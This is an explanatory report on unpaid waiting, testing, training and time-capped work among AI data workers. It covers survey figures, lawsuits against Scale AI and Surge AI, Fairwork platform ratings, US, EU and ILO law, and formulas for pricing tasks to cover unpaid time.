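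Once workers join a project, they have to learn its guidelines and keep up with changes. An AI fact checker in Florida said that three or four revisions in quick succession had wasted hundreds of hours of workers' time, "both paid and unpaid". A rater in Ohio said that employers suggested training instead of requiring it to avoid paying for it. Both took part in a survey by a union and an advocacy group, described below.

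Waiting has also changed, since workers on a project often depend on its managers to release tasks, whereas Mechanical Turk's workers searched a public list. A South African worker whom the Pulitzer Center calls Tasneem starts her day on Mindrift's Discord server and spends much of the day refreshing the screen. When managers announced one project, workers had to post elephant emojis to show their interest, and those who were too slow missed out.

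The last source of unpaid time is the time limit many companies put on each task. A search rater at Telus, a contractor that works on Google products, said that if a video review had a limit of five minutes and took ten, the company paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus raters reported, the worker would receive $1.17 for the ten minutes, or $7 an hour. An hourly rate with such a cap works like a fixed reward for any task that takes longer than the limit.

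Work can also go unpaid when a task's time limit runs out, much as it does with a timed-out HIT. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't finished. On another project, workers had two hours to make an AI system break its rules and earned nothing if they failed, however well they had worked.

### A union survey of 160 American data workers

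The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. A few worked for Mercor, Prolific or Mechanical Turk.

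Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Many were employees of contractors rather than freelancers:

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Elsewhere, the report gives the share of independent contractors as 23%. On either figure, the results for contractors rest on fewer than 40 people.

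Of the respondents, 66% said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% said they spent more than eight hours. Only 30% said their employers paid them for time when no tasks were available.

These percentages overlap, so they do not show how many people waited without pay. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of respondents waited three hours or more and did not report being paid for it. The same calculation gives no minimum for waits of more than eight hours, because the 26% who waited that long could all be among the 30% who received pay.

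For those who did wait unpaid, the effect could be large. A worker with the median wage and median paid hours would have these results:

| Unpaid waiting per week | Unpaid share | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 9% | $13.59 |
| 8 hours | 22% | $11.76 |

The table leaves out training and tests. Among respondents, 53% said they were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for jobs, and 26% said they were not paid for training. Unpaid training was much more common among independent contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%). The report gives 25% for all employees, but that would make the overall share about 31%, not 26%. The figures are consistent if the 25% refers only to part-time employees.

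Most respondents (69%) had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of these time limits. The survey did not measure how many minutes respondents worked beyond the limits, so the accounts of unpaid overruns come from the interviews.

Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included. Of these, about 16 (73%) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid have more reason to do the calculation, so this percentage probably does not hold for the other respondents.

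How the organisers recruited respondents also limits what the survey can show. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The organisers told respondents in the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that one aim was to help organisations "build worker power". The union was already campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic, one of the most common employers in the sample. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may be too high for American data workers as a whole.

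Other features of the survey could make unpaid time look smaller. Respondents had to have had a data-work job in the previous six months, which excluded people who took tests and never got work. Those who worked for several companies answered only about the one that gave them the most hours, so the survey missed any unpaid time at the others. The survey is good evidence that American companies leave some waiting, testing and training unpaid, but weak evidence of how often they do so.

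### Allegations in court

Workers have made similar claims in lawsuits against Scale AI. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed a class action in San Francisco in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to cut or deny pay for projects that exceeded its time limits. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, also alleged that workers had to train and familiarise themselves with projects off the clock.

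Scale disputed the claims and later agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel report no step after the court's preliminary approval. The settlement also resolved claims about overtime and other matters, so its size is weak evidence of how many hours of training or overrun went unpaid.

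Amber Rogowicz, who worked for Outlier from March to June 2024, sued in January 2025. According to *Scale AI hit by its second employee wage lawsuit*, she alleged that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for half of them. She put her effective pay at $15 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16 at the time. If that figure averages her pay over all ten hours, she earned about $30 per paid hour, within the range McKinney said Scale had promised. The two complaints are therefore consistent, but neither is independent evidence of the hours worked.

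Gazetteer SF reports that a former full-time employee alleged in a later suit that Scale's tracking software missed meetings, phone calls and other work away from the computer, and that the company stopped paying for a task once its allotted time had passed. Rogowicz's case was still in the pre-trial stage at that point. The settlement's terms are broad enough to cover Californians who worked for Outlier in 2024, but King & Siegel do not mention her case by name. Gazetteer SF also reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale.

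Clarkson filed a similar class action against Surge AI on 20 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports the central claim that Surge wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors and so denied them the minimum wage and overtime. According to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the complaint also alleges that workers had to do a great deal of unpaid training and testing before they could start on a project. Both reports date from the filing, before any court had tested the allegations.

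*AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes a suit over contractor status against a company that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The suit concerns payroll taxes and benefits rather than unpaid time, and a court could decide such a case without calculating how long workers waited for tasks.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scored 16 online work platforms out of ten. It examined their contracts and policies, asked managers for evidence, and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. It surveyed up to 70 workers on each global platform, spread fairly evenly across continents. Fairwork did not intend the sample to be representative and used the survey mainly to check how platforms' policies worked in practice.

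Platforms that handle data work or similar small tasks were scored on payment. The first point required platforms to have systems for paying workers on time for all completed work, and the second required evidence that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage.

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Pay for completed work | Local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No |
| Appen | 3 | No | No |
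| Remotasks (owned by Scale AI) | 2 | No | No |
| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| Microworkers | 0 | No | No |
| Mechanical Turk | 0 | No | No |

"No" means that Fairwork did not find enough evidence to award the point, so it does not prove that a platform broke the standard. Workers on a platform with a "Yes" in the third column may still have had unpaid time. Prolific, for example, could pay for every completed study and still leave people waiting for the next one.

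Fairwork also asks platforms to change their policies. In one such change, Appen revised its rules on tests that workers take before jobs and reduced the number of unpaid assessments, though Fairwork does not report how many hours this saved. The ratings did not include Mercor, Surge AI or Outlier.

Reporting from Africa describes the problem in more detail but does not measure how common it is. The Pulitzer Center's reporters collected more than 5,770 job advertisements that Mindrift posted between mid-March and mid-July 2025. The advertisements covered 62 countries but used only 238 job titles, and South Africa had the third-highest number. Many workers told the reporters they had waited weeks or months after onboarding without receiving a task.

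Not all of that counts as working time, but the hours Tasneem spends refreshing her screen do. So does the time that Blessing, a Nigerian worker, spent on assessments. They took nearly three months, and she waited another month for her first task. Mindrift blocked her account after six months, and she has never received the money in it, about $140. She said the company told her she had broken a rule but didn't say which one.

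A Mindrift spokesperson said that the amount of work fluctuates and that the company needs a large pool of workers because most work only a few hours a week. The pool had reached 10,000 members by July 2025. A large pool lets a company staff a project quickly, as did the paid retainers that Bernstein and colleagues tested on Mechanical Turk. But Mindrift pays only for completed tasks, so it costs the company almost nothing when workers wait longer.

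AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who reported working an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. Unpaid work made up 34% of their working time, or about 32 minutes per paid hour, compared with 20 minutes in the ILO's 2017 survey. These self-reported figures predate most of the hourly projects described here.

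### What the companies' own records could show

None of this evidence comes from a plugin or independent activity log like those researchers used on Mechanical Turk, so it does not include a measured unpaid share of working time for Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor or Prolific. A plugin that timed only a platform's own pages would miss more working time than it did on Mechanical Turk, because project workers wait for announcements on Slack or Discord and attend onboarding by video call.

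The companies themselves probably hold much of the missing data. Telus's raters work with a task timer, and McKinney alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software before she started. Based on how such systems work, the companies' records would probably include the following:

| Activity | Likely record | Likely gap |
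|---|---|---|
| Tests | When the applicant started and submitted | Preparation beforehand |
| Onboarding and training | Attendance at calls, time on course pages | "Suggested" reading done elsewhere |
| Changed guidelines | When the worker opened the document | How long they spent reading it |
| Waiting | Time logged in with no task available | Watching a chat channel, being on call |
| Work past the limit | Start, finish and paid time for each task | Breaks during the task |

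Unpaid work past a task's time limit would be the easiest to calculate. A company that cuts pay when a task runs over must know both the limit and how long the task was open. The unpaid time is the difference between the two, minus any breaks. Waiting time would be harder to calculate because login times, like the Crowd Workers log, do not separate work from idle time, though screenshots or mouse activity could help.

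Giving researchers such detailed records would carry risks for workers. After a data breach at Mercor, workers filed at least seven lawsuits over its handling of their data, according to The Jerusalem Post. One alleged that the company had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. In a statement quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Mercor said it strongly disputed the claims. Researchers could calculate most of the unpaid time from task times, login times and payments alone, without seeing workers' screens.

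## Which hours the law and pay standards count, and what a fair task price is

Mechanical Turk workers seldom had a legal claim to pay for the unpaid time that researchers measured, because minimum wage laws usually protect only employees. The Participation Agreement classified workers as independent contractors. In it, Amazon called the site a "venue" and denied being a party to any dealings between workers and requesters. The agreement also made workers responsible for obeying any legal limits on their own hours. To recover pay for an hour spent searching for tasks, a worker would have had to prove both that somebody employed them and that searching counted as work.

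### American rules on waiting and preparation

The US Fair Labor Standards Act guarantees employees at least $7.25 an hour. Courts decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor by looking at the "economic reality" of the relationship, chiefly how far the worker depends on the company instead of running their own business. A contract that calls the worker a contractor does not settle the question.

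The leading case on waiting time is *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), in which employees of a Texas meatpacking plant sought pay for nights they had spent on call for fire alarms. The Supreme Court held that waiting could be work, depending on the facts. The time counts if the employee was "engaged to wait", but not if they were "waiting to be engaged". Under the Department of Labor's regulations, a messenger who does a crossword between assignments is working, but an employee is off duty if the employer has fully released them for long enough to use the time for their own purposes.

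Someone refreshing the list of HITs would probably have been "waiting to be engaged", since no requester had told them to be there and they could leave at any moment. A search rater who is on shift and logged into an employer's task system when the queue empties has a stronger claim to be paid for the wait, because their situation is much like the messenger's. A worker who watches a Discord channel all day for a project announcement is somewhere in between.

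Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, employers need not pay for preparation, or for other activities before or after the main work, unless these are "integral and indispensable" to it. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), warehouse workers who filled Amazon orders sought pay for the roughly 25 minutes a day they said they spent in anti-theft screening. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could have packed boxes without the screening, even though the employer required it.

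This test is much narrower than the definition of invisible labour. Reading a HIT's instructions would probably pass, because nobody can label images without knowing the labels, but checking a requester's reputation probably would not. A separate regulation lets an employer leave training unpaid only if, among other conditions, it is voluntary and not directly related to the job. An employer who only "suggests" that raters study new guidelines would have trouble meeting those conditions.

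Even an employee whose waiting time counts as work may be owed no extra pay under the federal minimum wage. Most federal courts divide a week's total pay by the total hours and compare that average with the minimum, so well-paid hours can make up for unpaid ones. A worker with the median wage and hours in the TechEquity survey who also waited eight unpaid hours would average $11.76 an hour, above the federal minimum of $7.25. California does not allow this averaging. In *Gonzalez v. Downtown LA Motors* (2013), a state appeals court held that mechanics paid by the repair were owed separate pay for time spent waiting for cars. A data worker paid by the task could make the same argument in California, but only as an employee, which is why the pending data-work lawsuits focus so heavily on whether workers are employees or contractors.

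### The CrowdFlower and German cases

Christopher Otey sued CrowdFlower in 2012. The company passed its customers' tasks to workers through Mechanical Turk and other sites. He alleged that it was an employer and paid less than the minimum wage. The parties settled, so the court did not decide whether online task workers were employees or which of their hours counted toward the minimum wage.

Workers could sue CrowdFlower as a single company, but most Mechanical Turk workers dealt with many requesters. Thousands of requesters had only one HIT each in the Crowd Workers log. If a worker searched for an hour and then did 40 HITs for 15 requesters, there was no obvious way to decide how much of that hour each requester owed.

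A German crowdworker had more success in court. He used an app to take small jobs checking how shops and petrol stations displayed products, and had completed 2,978 in 11 months when the operator cut him off. On 1 December 2020 the Federal Labour Court ruled that he had been an employee, although he never had to accept a job and the operator never had to offer one. The court relied on how the platform worked in practice. The platform gave him simple jobs with step-by-step instructions, required him to do them himself, and used a rating system that rewarded continuous work. Users who had done more jobs could hold several at once and combine them on one route, which raised their hourly pay.

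Requesters on Mechanical Turk similarly reserved better tasks for people with thousands of approved HITs. But the German operator ran the whole system, while on Mechanical Turk the requesters wrote the tasks, set the filters and judged the results. A data-work company that recruits, instructs and rates its own workers more closely resembles the German operator.

The court did not award the man wages for his unpaid time either. It sent his pay claim back to a lower court to work out the usual pay for such a job, because fees agreed with a supposed freelancer do not automatically become an employee's wage.

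### Convention 193

The International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the convention covers online work such as data labelling, and the United States voted against it. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reproduces the articles on pay. De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, reads the definition of a platform as excluding noticeboards and job boards. That exclusion probably would not have applied to Mechanical Turk, because it handled payments and graded workers.

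The Convention's protection of pay depends on status:

| Article | Who benefits | What a ratifying state must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10(1) | All platform workers | Ensure that they receive the pay they are due, on time and in full |
| 10(2) | Employees only | Ensure at least the minimum wage, where there is one, and compensation for expenses under national law |
| 10(3) | Workers who are not employees | Consider whether to extend measures such as the minimum wage to them |
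| 11 | All platform workers | Require platforms to give clear information about pay and deductions |
| 15 | All platform workers | Require access to a review, where appropriate, when an automated decision withholds money due |

None of these articles mentions waiting, searching or unpaid training. *The ILO Platform Labor Convention and Data Work* (Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) had recommended defining paid time to include training, waiting and preparation. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) had called for pay for waiting and availability. It also criticised a draft that would have extended the minimum wage to non-employees "to the extent possible and as appropriate". The adopted text is even weaker, because a state can consider the extension and decide against it.

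The Convention could arguably still be read to cover waiting time. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, legal director of a transport workers' federation, points out that two older ILO conventions define hours of work as time at the employer's disposal, and that the ILO's expert committee says employees must be paid for that time. The argument is reasonable for an employee on shift, but weaker for someone browsing tasks from many clients, who is not clearly at anyone's disposal.

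Article 15 could help with rejected work, but only if software made the decision. It would not cover a requester who read an answer and refused to pay for it.

The Convention was not in force in early December 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, it takes effect 12 months after two states have registered ratifications, so June 2027 is the earliest date. It will bind only states that ratify it. Unions in Mauritius were pressing their government to ratify it in September, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The ILO had also planned a non-binding Recommendation with more detailed guidance, but Human Rights Watch reports that negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

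### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts point to direction and control by the platform. The platform then has to prove otherwise. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that the Convention has no such presumption.

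The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it does not cover a labeller in Nairobi who works for a German company. Its preamble mentions microwork and gives tagging as an example, so the directive is clearly meant to cover data labelling.

It sets no wage and has no article on paying for unpaid time. Its preamble cites a rule from the EU's Court of Justice that standby time counts as working time if it significantly restricts what else the worker can do. A worker who must answer within seconds would have a better case than one who can reply that evening. But EU working-time law mainly limits hours, and national law sets what employers must pay for them, so a country could count standby as working time and still allow a lower rate for it.

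Other parts of the directive may matter more for unpaid time. People, including the self-employed, can demand written reasons when an automated system refuses payment for their work. In disputes about these rights, courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. This could include the task times and login records a worker needs to show how long they worked.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed three countries that had done so, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok,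 taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with them. In the other member states, workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until their own parliament has written it into law.

### Voluntary pay standards

Some organisations set pay standards that apply whether or not the worker is an employee. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, published guidelines for buying data work in 2022. The guidelines advise developers to pay at least a local living wage and to run a pilot first. A pilot can show how long the task and its instructions take, but not how long people spend looking for the task, so a developer who relies on the pilot alone will pay a living wage only for the hours spent on tasks.

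Fairwork's principles come closer to counting the whole working day. Fairwork recognises applying for jobs as working time and asks platforms to reduce it, for instance by limiting how many workers compete for the same jobs. This demand is separate from its minimum wage rule, and a platform could meet it without paying workers for any of the time they spend searching.

Prolific has the most precise rule. It has long required researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommended $12, based on how long participants actually take. Researchers who screen people out during a study must pay them a small fixed amount. Participants earn nothing for watching for studies or answering the profile questions that determine their eligibility. The ILO's 2017 survey found that Prolific's workers spent 14 unpaid minutes per paid hour, which would reduce the $8 minimum to $6.49. Most workers told IG Metall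 that they searched for at least an hour per paid hour, which would reduce it to $4 or less.

### Calculating a price that covers unpaid time

A requester who wants workers to earn a target wage over all their hours has to pay more for the hours spent on tasks:

hourly task rate = target wage ÷ (1 − unpaid share)

The reward for one task is this rate multiplied by the task's length in hours. With the federal minimum wage of $7.25 as the target, the estimates from the studies of Mechanical Turk give these prices:

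| Unpaid share | Source of the estimate | Hourly task rate | Reward for a three-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Crowd Workers log, lowest | $7.63 | $0.38 |
| 25% | ILO survey, 2017 | $9.67 | $0.48 |
| 33% | Toxtli and colleagues, all workers | $10.82 | $0.54 |
| 45% | Toxtli and colleagues, India | $13.18 | $0.66 |
| 49% | Crowd Workers log, highest | $14.22 | $0.71 |

When 25% of working time is unpaid, the wage has to rise by a third to make up for it, because the worker does 20 unpaid minutes for every 60 paid ones. Adding only 25% gives $9.06 per paid hour, which comes to $6.80 an hour over all the time worked.

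Errors in estimating the unpaid share of working time change the worker's hourly wage. If a requester assumes 25% and the true share is 33%, the $9.67 rate yields $6.48 an hour. If the requester assumes 33% and the true share is 25%, the worker earns $8.12 an hour. Errors also cost more as the share grows, because each extra percentage point adds about 13 cents to the required hourly rate near 25% and about 28 cents near 49%.

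The rate needs a large increase whether unpaid time is 25% or 33% of working time, because leaving it at $7.25 would give the worker between $4.86 and $5.44 an hour. The range from the Crowd Workers log is too wide to set a price.

Misjudging how long a task takes can lower a worker's pay more than misjudging the unpaid share. If a requester allows for a 25% unpaid share but thinks a four-and-a-half-minute task takes three minutes, the worker earns $4.83 an hour. Whiting and colleagues found errors at least this large among requesters who were trying to pay fairly, so a requester should time the task properly before worrying about the exact unpaid share.

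A single percentage for unpaid time also suits some tasks badly. If each task takes one minute to find, a three-minute task takes four minutes in total and a 30-minute survey takes 31. At $7.25 an hour, the fair rewards are 48 cents and $3.75. Searching is 25% of the total time for the shorter task, but assuming the same share for the survey would raise its price to $4.83. A worker doing a batch of 100 labelling tasks might search only once. Unpaid time also varies between workers. At $10.82 per hour of paid task time, the Masters in Toxtli and colleagues' study would have averaged about $8.66 per hour of total working time, and the others about $6.17.

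Regulators already use this kind of calculation for drivers. New York City's 2019 pay rule for ride-hailing divided a per-minute rate of 28.7 cents by 58%, the share of time that drivers then had a passenger, to get 49.5 cents. British Columbia requires at least 120% of its minimum wage for time on a ride or delivery. That is enough to cover the minimum wage for all working time if no more than 17% of it is unpaid. Subasinghe puts the unpaid share on gig platforms as high as 40%. At that share, a worker paid the 120% rate would earn 72% of the minimum wage.

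The US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is too low to be a fair target, because it has not risen since 2009 and contractors pay both the worker's and the employer's share of payroll taxes. The formula also works with a living wage or the minimum wage where the worker lives.

### Whether all necessary time deserves pay

Advocates of paying for unpaid time argue that whoever causes it should pay for it. A requester who writes confusing instructions wastes workers' time, and so does a platform with a poor search page. If neither pays for that time, neither has much reason to reduce it.

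Opponents of paying for waiting time reply that it is hard to verify. A login record does not show whether someone is looking for tasks or watching television, so paying people to be logged in would pay for both. Waiting can also overlap with paid work, as it could under the retainers that Bernstein and colleagues tested. A person logged into three platforms for an hour could collect three hours' waiting pay, or finish a task on one while the other two paid them to wait.

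The harder objection to answer is that paying for all logged-in time could reduce workers' flexibility. Workers on Mechanical Turk valued choosing their own hours, including hours when little work was available. A company that had to pay everyone who logged in would probably limit who could log in. In 2019, after New York's pay rule began, Uber and Lyft started locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low. This reduced unpaid waiting, but drivers lost some of their freedom to work when they liked.

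These objections are much weaker for other kinds of unpaid time. Companies probably already have records of tests, training calls and overruns. A worker can't usually take a timed test for one company while labelling images for another. Flexibility also doesn't justify paying a rater for only five minutes of a ten-minute review. The case for payment is strong for tests, required training, overruns and tasks that fail through the requester's fault. It is weaker for open-ended waiting when the worker is free to do other things.

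### Whether higher prices bring more searching

Another objection is that higher prices don't raise hourly earnings in the end, because better pay attracts more people, who compete for the same tasks and spend longer looking for them. The best evidence comes from ride-hailing. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied what happened when Uber changed its fares in American cities. After a fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose, then returned to about their old level within roughly two months because drivers spent less of their time carrying passengers. Hall and Knoepfle had worked for Uber, which also supplied the data.

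The same process would have wasted workers' time on a task platform. Suppose workers earn $7.25 per paid hour but 25% of their working time is unpaid, so they make $5.44 an hour overall. Requesters then raise the rate to $9.67 per paid hour to bring the overall wage up to the $7.25 minimum. If new people searching for tasks push the overall wage back down to $5.44, the unpaid share rises to 44%. If requesters still buy as much work, they pay a third more in total, but workers spend a third more hours earning it.

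This effect could have been weaker on Mechanical Turk than on Uber, because Amazon restricted new accounts abroad and requesters' filters kept newcomers away from many tasks. But 88% of respondents to the ILO's survey wanted more online task work, so existing workers might have supplied the extra hours. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that workers responded only weakly to the reward on an individual HIT. This suggests that one generous requester would not have attracted many more workers, but it does not show what would have happened if every requester had raised pay.

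The Uber result suggests that the unpaid share can change after a price rise. It is still a poor argument for leaving pay low, because the extra searching depends on the platform letting in more people than it has work for. A company that recruits for particular projects can control how many people it lets in.

### Requester, platform or both

Raising task prices is the simplest way to pay for unpaid time, since a requester can do it without anyone's permission. But higher prices help only workers who complete tasks, not those who search for an hour and find nothing or who fail an unpaid test. A requester also cannot improve the platform's search page, however long its workers spend searching.

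The platform can pay for unpaid working time, and it has the records to measure that time. On Mechanical Turk, though, Amazon's standard fee would not have covered this pay, so Amazon would have had to charge requesters more. The 20% fee on an hour of task time at $7.25 came to $1.45, while paying for 20 unpaid minutes at the same wage would have cost $2.42.

Under a shared arrangement, the requester and the platform could each pay for the time they cause a worker to spend. Suppose a worker loses five minutes to a requester's faulty pages and 15 to searching and checking payments for every hour of tasks. At $7.25 an hour, the requester would pay $7.85 for 65 minutes and the platform $1.81 for the other 15. The total is $9.67, the same as under the simple price formula. Requesters would probably still bear most of the cost through fees, but each side would save money by wasting less of the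 worker's time.
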